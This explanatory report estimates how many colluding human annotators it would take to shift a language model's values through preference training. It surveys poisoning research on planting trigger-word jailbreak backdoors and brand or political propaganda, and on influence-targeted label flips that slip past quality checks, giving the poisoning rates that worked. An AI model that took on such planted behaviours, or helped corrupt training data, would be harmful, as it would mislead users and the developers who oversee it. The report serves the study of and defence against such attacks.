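# How many colluding annotators does it take to shift a model's values?

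## How do annotators' judgments end up in a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from text. Some of their preferences come from annotators, people whom a company pays or invites to compare, rate or write model answers for training. Annotators' choices help to teach a model how cautious to be, how readily to agree with the person asking, and which considerations to prioritise when a question has no settled answer.

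The number of colluding annotators needed to shift a model's values matters because so many people use the same few models. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of December 2026 that relays Bloomberg. If a few dozen annotators could tilt how such a model handles questions of religion, family or politics, they would influence a very large number of conversations, and hardly any users would know it. There would be less to worry about if it took thousands of annotators, spread over several countries and employers. No published study appears to have measured the number for a deployed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market. Any figure is therefore an estimate based on smaller experiments, theorems and the little that companies disclose about their workforce.

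### From a pair of answers to a score

Annotators' judgments traditionally enter a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that can only continue text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers until it follows instructions, and then collect annotators' comparisons of different answers.

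For each prompt, the model writes two answers and an annotator marks the better one. This judgment is called a preference comparison. Many interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to A or B before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be wrong or even bad. Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

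Developers also want annotators to compare answers from the model in training, or from a closely related model, so the work comes in rounds. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, with labels arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away much of the early data. If developers retrain the model between rounds, early labels affect the answers that later annotators compare.

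Training needs many more scores than people could supply by hand. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers as annotators would. It is usually a language model itself, altered so that it produces one number for a prompt and an answer. The standard way of fitting it is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

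P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

Suppose that 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 of them choose A. The gap in score that best fits their votes is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0. If ten of the 73 switch to B, the gap falls to about 0.53. If 23 switch, the two answers tie, and one more switch puts B ahead.

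A minority of labels affects the fit because a label that contradicts the reward model's current prediction moves the gap more than one that confirms it. When the gap is 1.0, each label for A pushes it up with a force of 0.27 and each label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73, so the pushes balance at 73 labels for A and 27 for B.

Unlike in this example, companies seldom have a hundred people judge one pair. A single network also scores all the answers, so a label on one pair changes the scores of answers to similar prompts. Counting votes pair by pair therefore will not show how many colluding annotators it takes to shift a model's values.

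### From a score to a habit

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training this way once used fairly little data. For InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last step.

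Left to itself, the process overshoots. The reward model is an imperfect copy of annotators' judgment, and a language model trained hard enough against it drifts towards answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. What they maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β is a number that the developers choose. A large β holds the model close to its starting point.

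This choice affects how strongly annotators' labels influence the model. Lambert derives the model that would maximise the formula exactly. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives A and B from the example equally often. With β at 1, the trained model chooses A over B 73% of the time, the same share as the annotators. With β at 0.5, it chooses A about 88% of the time, which exaggerates the annotators' preference. If ten annotators switch sides, the 88% drops to about 74%. Actual training runs only approximate this ideal, but a lower β still amplifies the annotators' preferences, so the same group of annotators could have a larger effect in one training run than in another with identical data. The starting model matters as well, because an answer that it would almost never have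 given stays rare unless the gap in reward is large.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on annotators' comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model. DPO uses the same labels and pursues the same penalised objective as training with a reward model.

### Where else do a model's values come from?

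When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, this stage of training relied almost entirely on human comparisons. It now also uses several other sources.

A developer's written specification can also shape a model's values. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec on how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. A handful of people can write such a document, so a small group could influence a model this way instead of through annotation. How closely the model follows the specification depends on how much effort the developer puts into training for it, and outsiders can rarely check.

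Judgments can also come from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the annotator and picks the better of two answers. Anthropic's constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of this method. A model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and developers train on the revised versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using a principle, and its picks go into a reward model just as human picks would. Developers use AI feedback partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb, which is relevant to coalitions, is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. A biased AI judge will apply the same bias to every comparison it makes.

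Ordinary users also contribute by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and occasionally by choosing between two answers. Some companies train on these ratings, and others use them only to evaluate their models.

Laboratory documents from 2026 suggest that human comparisons are still one of the sources, though the evidence is limited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, uses the same words. European rules also require a description of the training data for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents, and adds that chats may enter training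 when users send feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise allow it.

Together, these statements make it very likely that paid annotators' comparisons still help shape Claude, but they do not show by how much. "Preference data" could include AI judges' picks as well as people's, and Anthropic gives no figure for either. OpenAI discloses less on this point. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its vendors create data, some of it with experienced professionals, and that OpenAI also uses synthetic data and may use customers' conversations. The summary does not mention preference comparisons.

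Lambert, whose book is current to November 2026, reaches a similar position from a practitioner's perspective. Academic experiments find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown outside the companies, so any estimate of how many annotators it takes to shift a current model has to rely on a guess about the share of human labels.

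### What "values" means here

In this report, a language model's values are its measurable tendencies to favour some answers over others on questions where people's moral, political or religious commitments lead them to disagree. Whether the model has convictions is a separate and much harder question. Suppose researchers ask a model many times, in varied wording, whether a man should give up a job abroad to look after his ailing father. It recommends going home in 60% of its replies before a round of training and in 45% afterwards. If the researchers have set their threshold at ten percentage points, the model has undergone a value shift on that question. In practice they would use a set of questions, since quirks of phrasing may affect the answers to any single one. Longer answers, a common result of annotators' tastes, are a change of style and would not count as a value shift.

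This definition is modest because, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, "value" has a precise numerical sense in reinforcement learning and a very different moral sense in ordinary speech, and technical work seldom defines the moral one. They treat a reward model as a training target, without assuming that it represents human values accurately. They also cite economists who doubt that measured preferences reveal what people value, since a choice can equally reflect a social norm, a sense of duty or a legal constraint.

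Annotators' judgments are also constrained by an instruction manual. An annotator who picks the more cautious answer because the guidelines require it is passing on the company's values. Lambert treats it as an open question whether professional annotators mostly follow such guidelines or their own leanings. Colluding annotators would have to either limit themselves to choices the guidelines leave open or defy the guidelines.

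### Collusion and its lookalikes

Collusion occurs when two or more annotators coordinate their labels instead of judging independently. This includes colleagues who copy each other's answers to finish early, even if they have no political aim. Lone sabotage is deliberate mislabelling by one person. Careless annotators mislabel unintentionally because they are rushed, bored or confused about the task. Sometimes people who have never spoken to each other give the same unusual answers because a shared language, faith or profession has led them to the same opinion.

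When 100 annotators compare the earlier pair of answers and favour A by 73 to 27, the gap in reward is about 1.0. Replacing one of them, at random, with a saboteur who always votes for B reduces the gap to 0.96. If 20 annotators stop reading and choose by coin toss, the gap falls to about 0.77. Random carelessness like this moves every gap towards zero but does not give the less popular answer the higher reward. If 20 annotators are instead replaced by people who have agreed to vote for B, the gap falls to 0.34. It also falls to 0.34 if the 20 replacements have made no such agreement and believe that B is better.

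The standard fitting formula has no term for who gave a label or why, so a colluding group and an honest group of the same size have exactly the same effect on the model if they give the same labels. The minimum coalition size is the smallest number of annotators whose coordinated labels could cause a stated value shift. It is therefore also a rough guide to how many like-minded people a company could hire by accident before its model changed.

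Labels alone often can't distinguish carelessness from sabotage. Careless annotators who habitually choose the longer answer will agree with one another suspiciously often, and a single saboteur using several accounts produces labels that look like a group's. Telling these cases apart takes other evidence, such as messages between annotators, the timing of their work, or the reasons they give when a supervisor asks. Lambert lists as an unresolved question in the field whether disagreement between annotators should count as noise or signal. A company that treats it as noise and discards labels that stray too far from the majority may remove some sabotage, but it will also remove the votes of annotators who read both answers carefully and disagreed.

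## What is the smallest coalition, and how is it measured?

If a company has recorded which annotator gave each label in its training data, it could in principle pick a group of annotators, change their labels in whatever way would have the most effect, retrain the model and measure how far its values moved. Repeating this for every possible group would reveal the minimum coalition size.

More formally, let N be the set of annotators, D the data they labelled, T the training procedure and V a measure of the trained model's values, such as the percentage of replies that advise a man to go home to his ailing father. Let d be the threshold for a value shift. For any group S within N, let D_S be a version of the data in which the members of S have relabelled their own comparisons however they like, while everyone else's labels stay the same. Then

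minimum coalition size = the smallest number of people in a group S for which some D_S gives |V(T(D_S)) − V(T(D))| ≥ d

If the answer is one, a single annotator could cause the shift without colluding. If even the whole pool could not cause it, there is no smallest coalition. Training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so V should be averaged over several runs.

Nobody could find the smallest coalition by trying every group. A pool of 1,000 annotators contains about eight trillion groups of five, and each group could relabel its data in a huge number of ways. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) had the same problem with a similar quantity, the smallest proportion of a study's data whose removal would change the result by a given amount. With 400 observations and one second per analysis, checking every set of four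 would take more than 33 years. So they estimate how much each observation contributes to the result, then rerun the analysis once without the most influential ones. If the result changes enough, a set of that size is sufficient, although a smaller one may exist.

Experiments with coalitions can also establish only an upper bound. If researchers relabel twelve annotators' data and the model's values shift, the smallest coalition has at most twelve members. A failed attempt doesn't show that more than twelve are needed, because a different twelve or a more effective relabelling might have worked.

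### A toy case

Suppose there are 100 prompts about family duty, each with an answer A that puts family first and an answer B that puts career first. Twenty annotators judge five prompts each, and 60 of the 100 judgments favour A. If we assume for simplicity that the reward model gives every A one score and every B another, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Flipping ten of the labels for A produces a tie, and flipping an eleventh puts B ahead, with a gap of ln(49/51), or about −0.04. Two annotators have only ten labels, so they can't reverse the preference. Three have fifteen, which is enough if they would honestly have chosen A at least eleven times in total. If the pool contains three such annotators, the minimum coalition size is three, or 15% of the pool. If every annotator would have chosen A exactly three times out of five, each would have only three labels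 to flip, and the coalition would need four members.

Recruiting annotators who already choose B every time would not help, because they have no choices of A to change. The coalition has to consist of people who would otherwise have favoured A. Conviction alone is unlikely to bring them together, so recruiting them would probably take money or pressure.

In voting theory, *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) uses "margin of victory" for the smallest group of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, whatever their preferences. "Coalitional manipulation" also requires the members to prefer the new winner. Minimum coalition size as defined above resembles the margin of victory, so the coalition can include annotators who take bribes as well as those who want the change.

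Requiring members to gain can make the smallest coalition larger. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, consider elections with at least three candidates. When each voter names one favourite, the smallest manipulating coalition is about as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up. Its members prefer the runner-up to the winner, so their original votes went to a third candidate, and switching each vote to the runner-up closes the gap by one. In the toy case, each flipped label closes the gap by two, so ten flips erase a lead of 20.

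Pritchard and Wilson also assume that every voter picks a ranking at random. The winner's lead and the coalition needed are then both typically of the order of the square root of the number of voters, which is very roughly 100 people out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million. The share needed shrinks as the pool grows, which would be worrying for large annotator pools, but this depends on opinion being almost evenly split. If 60% of labels favour A however many the company collects, reversing the preference always takes flipping about a tenth of them (101 out of 1,000, or 1,001 out of 10,000).

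### Why there is no single number

For the same twenty annotators, the minimum coalition size depends on the threshold. With the penalty β at 1, and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the trained model chooses A 60% of the time. If one annotator who always chose A switched to B, that could fall to 55%, and if two switched, to 50%. The minimum coalition is therefore one annotator for a shift of five percentage points and two for a shift of ten. A lower β amplifies the change. At 0.25, one annotator could take the model from about 84% to 69%, which is enough for a ten-point shift.

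Robust statistics, the study of how well calculations withstand bad data, has a measure with the most extreme threshold possible. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to alter to move a result without limit. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the version for a sample of n observations:

breakdown point = (1/n) × the smallest k for which altering k observations can move the result arbitrarily far

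The breakdown point of an average is 1/n, because a single extreme value can move the average by any amount. For a median it is about one half. In the toy case, the reward gap becomes infinite only if all 100 labels agree, which requires flipping at least the 40 labels for B. The breakdown point is therefore 40%, although flipping 11% of the labels is enough to reverse the preference. A training method with a high breakdown point could still let a small coalition shift the model's preferences.

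Davies and Gather prefer an infinite threshold because it keeps the definition simple, and they warn that a large finite number would spoil this. But a value shift measured as a percentage of replies can't go to infinity, so it needs a finite threshold. Hampel, who introduced the breakdown point in 1968, allowed for such variation, writing in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that "different needs require different definitions". Hampel also offers the rule of thumb that straight-line estimates of the effect of bad data tend to be very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, which is ten flips in the toy case. Extrapolating from the effect of a very small change in the labels predicts that ten flips will lower the gap by 0.42, and the true figure is 0.41. A language model is far more complicated than one fitted gap, so its influence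 estimates may be much less accurate.

The size a coalition needs also depends on the result it wants. Xia shows that when opinion is closely divided, the chance that a coalition of B voters could improve the result for its members grows in proportion to B/√n, where n is the number of voters, until B reaches about √n. Making the last-placed candidate win is much harder. With m candidates, under many common scoring rules, the chance grows in proportion to (B/√n) raised to the power m − 1. For four candidates and a coalition one tenth the size of √n, the first expression is 0.1 and the second is 0.001. By analogy, annotators could probably push a model from its most common position to a close second much more easily than to a position it rarely takes.

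Annotators who can only choose labels depend on the comparisons the company sends them. If one prompt in fifty concerns the question they care about, 98% of their work doesn't help them. Annotators who also write prompts could bring up the subject more often, so fewer of them might be enough. The formal definition covers only relabelling. If a company lets annotators write prompts or answers, the definition would have to let the members of S replace those too.

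The size of the smallest coalition depends heavily on what the colluders know. To pick the best three recruits in the toy case, an organiser has to know who would have chosen A. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) study coalitions whose members know one another's preferences and which results their joint vote could lead to, but not how anyone else will vote. They call a manipulation obvious if it makes possible a result that every member prefers to anything honest voting could bring, or rules out one that every member likes less than anything still possible. Under rules that always elect a candidate whom more than half of voters rank first, with three or more candidates and an odd number of voters, the smallest coalition with an obvious manipulation is a bare majority, such as 51 voters out of 101.

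A smaller group could still try, without being sure of success. Annotators have also read the company's guidelines and can guess how most of their colleagues will apply them, so a realistic coalition would fall somewhere between an organiser who knows every label and a group that knows none.

Finally, colluders may have to avoid being caught. If the company investigates any annotator in the toy case who flips more than two labels, eleven flips take six people instead of three. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports a comparable trade-off in a simulation of the system through which users of X rate fact-checking notes. Coordinated raters who targeted notes with a particular slant needed to be about 20% of all raters to suppress them completely. Raters who behaved badly towards every kind of note could break the system with a smaller share. The coordinated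 attack was easier to notice. It cut the share of targeted notes that the system published from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were largely unaffected. A company would notice the equivalent in a language model only if it tracked the targeted subject.

Some checks discourage collusion without setting a clear minimum size for a successful coalition. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) analyses a scheme that scores each person's report against their peers' reports. The penalty for colluding falls as the coalition grows and disappears only when everyone joins. For a scheme like this, measuring how much a coalition of a given size would lose may be more informative than looking for the smallest one that could succeed.

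### Counting who supplied the labels

A company could avoid most of these decisions by ignoring the model and counting who supplied the labels. The best-known such count comes from cryptocurrency, where users worry that a few firms or programmers could take over a network meant to have no central authority. Srinivasan and Lee proposed the Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017). For each essential part of a network, such as mining or the software its users run, they count the fewest entities that together control 51% of it. The network's coefficient is the lowest of these counts.

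Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored one, because a single program was running on most of the computers in each network. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledge that the result depends on which parts count as essential. If Ethereum's founder counts as an essential part, for example, Ethereum's score is automatically one.

The Nakamoto coefficient of the toy pool is eleven, because ten of its twenty annotators supply exactly half the labels. Yet three annotators could reverse the model's preference without a majority, because the other annotators disagree among themselves and the coalition only has to change which side has more labels. Srinivasan and Lee allow for thresholds other than 51%, but finding the right one for a language model would still take experiments.

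Harding's *Against the Minimum Majority Measure* raises several objections to the coefficient. Miners choose whether to reveal their names, exchanges have published false trading volumes, and correcting for this requires subjective judgments. A minority of miners can also attack Bitcoin if they are willing to bear the cost, so a count that stops at half misses part of the danger. The toy case shows that this objection is even stronger for annotators. Harding would also happily trade easy measurement for better privacy. Annotation involves a similar conflict, because a company can't count people reliably without keeping records of who they are.

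Several other measures summarise how unevenly a group shares out its work. In a pool of ten annotators who supply 300, 180, 140, 110, 80, 60, 50, 40, 25 and 15 labels (1,000 in total), the top-three share is 62%. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two annotators' label counts, divided by twice the mean count. It is zero when everyone contributes equally and approaches one when a single person in a large pool does everything. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, which for this pool is 0.30² + 0.18² and so on, or 0.169. Its inverse, 5.9, is the effective number of contributors, so the pool is about as concentrated as one with six annotators who contribute equally.

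| Measure | Ten equally busy annotators | The invented pool | The invented pool plus 90 people with one label each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three share | 30% | 62% | 57% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.100 | 0.169 | 0.142 |
| Effective number of contributors | 10 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Fewest annotators with more than half the labels | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The 90 newcomers nearly double the Gini coefficient, as if the pool had become much more concentrated. But the Herfindahl index falls slightly, and the same three annotators still supply most of the labels. Brown's *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* reports similar disagreements in real data. For the firms and pools that hold users' staked ether (the deposits that secure the Ethereum network), the Gini coefficient was 0.91 and the Herfindahl index only 0.20.

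Brown also repeats an example from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In one society, half the people share everything equally and the rest have nothing. In another, one person owns half of everything and everyone else shares the remainder equally. Both have practically the same Gini coefficient. But if labels were distributed this way among 1,000 annotators, supplying more than half of them would take 251 people in the first case and two in the second.

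The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor guide to coalition size. The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* dashboard for cryptocurrencies shows it next to the Nakamoto coefficient and a measure of entropy, so readers can at least see when the measures disagree. For annotators, the most useful figures are probably the shares of labels supplied by the busiest people. If experiments suggested that 25% of the labels were enough to shift a model's values, one annotator could supply them in the invented pool, while it would take three in a pool of ten equally busy people.

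### Why a share of labels is not a share of influence

All of these measures treat every label as equally powerful. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that some labels can have far more influence than others. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which model came first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets move the fitted scores the most. On MT-bench, which used expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, it took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes to change the winner, almost 800 times as large a share of the data.

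The Chatbot Arena result doesn't mean that two annotators could change a language model's values. The top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were already close, and Huang and colleagues could search for the most influential votes after everyone had voted, whereas colluding annotators would have to choose their labels in advance. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues only removed votes, and flipping a vote usually has a bigger effect than removing it.

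Large datasets can also be vulnerable. Broderick and colleagues found that removing one of the 16,500 observations in a study of small loans in Mexico changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits. They attribute such fragility to a signal that is weak compared with the noise in the data, and the fragility does not go away as a dataset grows. Some of the other findings they tested held up when as much as 10% of the data was removed. A model might therefore be hard to shift on questions where annotators broadly agree and easy to shift where they are divided, as they often are on values.

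Quality control can also increase a coalition's share of the data, because colluders who agree with one another can look more reliable than honest people who disagree. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulation in which half of the reports on language models' performance were malicious. A quality filter kept 50 malicious reports and ten honest ones, raising the malicious share from 50% to 83.3%.

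### Accounts, people and employers

The invented pool has ten accounts, and the three busiest supply most of the labels. If one person secretly runs the busiest and third-busiest accounts, two people control that majority. If both people work for the same contractor, one employer controls it. The same labels therefore give a coalition size of three, two or one, depending on whether we count accounts, people or employers.

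The formal definition counts people, but a company may be able to see only accounts. Counting accounts overstates the number of people when somebody has more than one account and understates it when people share one.

Organisations are just as hard to count. Brown's data list Lido, a service that held about 30% of all staked ether, as one entity, but Lido divides the work among 29 independent operators. It should count as one if the worry is a decision by Lido, and as 29 if the worry is an agreement among the operators. The same is true of a contractor that employs hundreds of annotators. A single manager could tell them all how to label a certain kind of question, but the annotators would have to follow the instruction, and any of them could report it.

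## How much dishonest feedback does it take to change a model?

Researchers have mostly approached this question by counting corrupted labels instead of people. In a typical experiment, they alter some of the comparisons in a public preference dataset as a dishonest annotator might, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original data. These studies are fairly cheap because nobody has to recruit colluders, but they measure corruption as a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are deliberately false or misleading. Converting that rate into a number of people takes a separate calculation.

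The experiments also differ in what the poisoned data is meant to do. Many plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger word or phrase. Others try to plant a particular claim or opinion, or to change how the model behaves for everyone. Value shifts are mostly of this last kind, which researchers have studied least.

### Early experiments with a hidden trigger

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an annotator who writes prompts, labels the answers, and wants to plant a secret word that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. They used about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the more harmless of two answers. They trained versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), which are the adjustable numbers inside a network.

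The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before any poisoning, the 7B version gave the more harmless answer a higher score in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut this to about 43% when the trigger was present, so the model now favoured the more harmful answer in most pairs. It was as accurate as before on ordinary prompts, so tests that used only those would not have revealed the problem.

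The finished language model was much more resistant. Rando and Tramèr tested it on 224 prompts with and without the secret word, which started to work only when they had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. This is partly because the reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model happens to produce one. They also suggest that the training process tolerates some poisoned data because it already has to tolerate disagreement among annotators.

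The 5% figure depended on the set-up. A rate of 3% was enough if the last stage ran through the prompts twice, or if all the poison concerned a single topic (Rando and Tramèr used murder), although the trigger then worked mainly on that topic. The set-up also helped the attacker, because nobody checked the labels and the same prompts were used to train both the reward model and the language model. Even so, Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

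Later work casts doubt on 5% as a general threshold. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on 21 models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They poisoned 3% of an Anthropic dataset so that a trigger would make each model mention one of four subjects (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). Averaged over the four subjects, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B.

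Model size did not explain the difference. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. Results also varied by topic within a single model. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentions of Trump rose by 47 points, while mentions of immigration rose by less than one.

Fu and colleagues found no sharp threshold either. When they varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5%, each extra percentage point multiplied the number of mentions by roughly the same factor. In another test, they poisoned 5% of a different dataset to make triggered answers worse in a chosen respect. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, and honesty scores fell by less than 12.

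Because of these differences, a company that measures the minimum coalition size for one model or subject can't assume that it holds for others.

### Changes that everyone would see

Colluders who want to shift a model's values have little use for a trigger, since they want to affect conversations with people who don't know it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model's answers longer in general, which is an innocuous change. They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset, choosing pairs whose labels favored the shorter answer, and trained a LLaMA 7B model on the result. It gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of test prompts. The average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the share of harmful replies rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%. In a variant, flipping 5% of the labels raised the frequency of exclamation marks from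 under 2% to 76%.

Neither result is a value shift, though both show that a small minority of labels can change a model's habits in general. But the other 95% of annotators had been asked to judge safety, and few of them would have deliberately voted against exclamation marks. On questions about religion or family, by contrast, honest annotators would be voting on the same thing the colluders wanted to change.

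The experiment closest to propaganda is *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The experimenters tried to make an 11B model bring up one of six subjects (Coca-Cola, Shell, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees or Antifa) and speak well or badly of it. They added 3,500 false comparisons to 349,000 from Reddit (1%), or 2,000 to an Anthropic dataset of 44,000 (4.6%).

The 24 attempts covered every combination of six subjects, two attitudes (praise and criticism) and two datasets, and 18 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the wanted opinion became more common over three rounds of training and ended up in at least 10% of replies. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, it ended up in at least 95% of the model's replies, while in five of the attempts at criticism, it ended up in 3% or less.

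These results probably overstate what a group of annotators could do. The attackers supplied whole answers as well as labels, and some of those answers were also used in an earlier stage, in which the model learns by copying good examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could influence only the reward model would probably fail unless the clean language model already mentioned the subject in the way the attacker wanted in more than about 5% of its answers. They recommend defending against the attack by taking the data for the reward model and the earlier stage from different sources. An operator would also soon withdraw a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in 95% of its replies.

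### Why chosen errors do more damage than random ones

Annotation data contains many honest mistakes and disagreements. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people judged pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Training on such data still works because errors with no consistent direction do little harm.

Wu trained reward models on comparisons in which some labels had been swapped at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters. The same effect took 33% in a model with 2 billion. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which few companies would notice.

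Deliberately chosen errors can have a far larger effect. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained 1B and 3B reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons, then flipped the labels that contributed most to the models' preference for safe answers. The table gives the 1B model's score on a standard safety test, which was 92.3 before any poisoning.

| Share of labels flipped | Random flips | Chosen flips |
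|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about 510 labels) | 93.2 | 83.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| 5% (about 5,100 labels) | 92.8 | 71.8 |

Ten times as many random flips had no visible effect on safety. The chosen flips also did not lower the model's score on ordinary chat, so a general quality check would have missed them. But Shi and colleagues did not train a language model, and Rando and Tramèr's experiment shows that damage to a reward model can fade before it reaches the finished language model.

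Arithmetic explains some of the difference. When 73 of 100 annotators chose A from the pair of answers, random flips mostly hit votes for A, but some hit votes for B and cancel part of the damage. Halving the gap in reward takes random flips in about 24% of the votes, which happens to lie between Wu's two figures. If every flip turns a vote for A into a vote for B, 11% is enough.

The concentration of false labels matters more than their number. Suppose that a company has 10,000 comparisons, of which 500 concern family duty, and that honest annotators favour the family-first answer in 365 of the 500. If 500 random errors are spread over the whole dataset, only about 25 fall on family duty. Roughly 18 of those switch a label from family to career and seven do the reverse, which leaves family ahead by 354 to 146. A coalition that flips labels only on this topic needs 116 flips, or 1.2% of the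 dataset, to put career ahead by 251 to 249. Random errors would have to affect 50% of labels just to produce a tie.

Finally, some comparisons affect training more than others, even on the same topic. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, repeated the hidden-trigger experiment with DPO on three 7B models. They used a model trained on clean data to find the most influential comparisons, and report that flipping 0.5% of the labels, chosen this way, worked about as well as flipping 4–5% at random.

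The comparison slightly overstates how well the chosen flips worked. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers from 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, a Llama 2 model scored 2.09 with 0.5% chosen flips and 2.45 with 4% random ones. After five passes, the scores were 3.42 and 3.43. On a second measure, which used a clean reward model as the judge, the chosen flips were still less effective than the random ones after five passes. The effect was stronger when the penalty β for moving away from the starting model was lower, as the formula for β would suggest.

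Real annotators would find it hard to choose their labels this well. Pathmanathan and colleagues could inspect a model trained on everybody's honest labels, but colluders would never see that model. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so practising on a public model might not help colluders much.

Researchers also disagree about which errors do the most damage. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swapping them on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the most clear-cut ones left it largely intact. Yet Shi and colleagues did great damage by flipping the labels on pairs whose responses differed sharply in safety. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning the most harmful conversations was only about as effective as poisoning random ones. Different measurements may explain some of the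 disagreement, since Wu looked at the reward signal as a whole and Shi and colleagues looked at one trait.

If Wu's result holds for questions of value, it is worrying, because close calls are common on such questions and are where a dishonest label is easiest to defend. An annotator would have trouble explaining why they chose the harmful answer to a plainly dangerous request, but not why they chose the career-first answer to a finely balanced family dilemma.

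Training methods for noisy data may not help either. Fu and colleagues tried a version of DPO built to cope with mislabelled comparisons, and it was almost as vulnerable as standard DPO. This is unsurprising if such methods are designed for random mistakes.

### A share or a fixed number?

A company can protect itself by collecting more data from honest people if an attack needs a certain share of the labels. This makes little difference if the attack needs a fixed number, because a handful of annotators could then be as dangerous to a dataset of ten million comparisons as to one of ten thousand.

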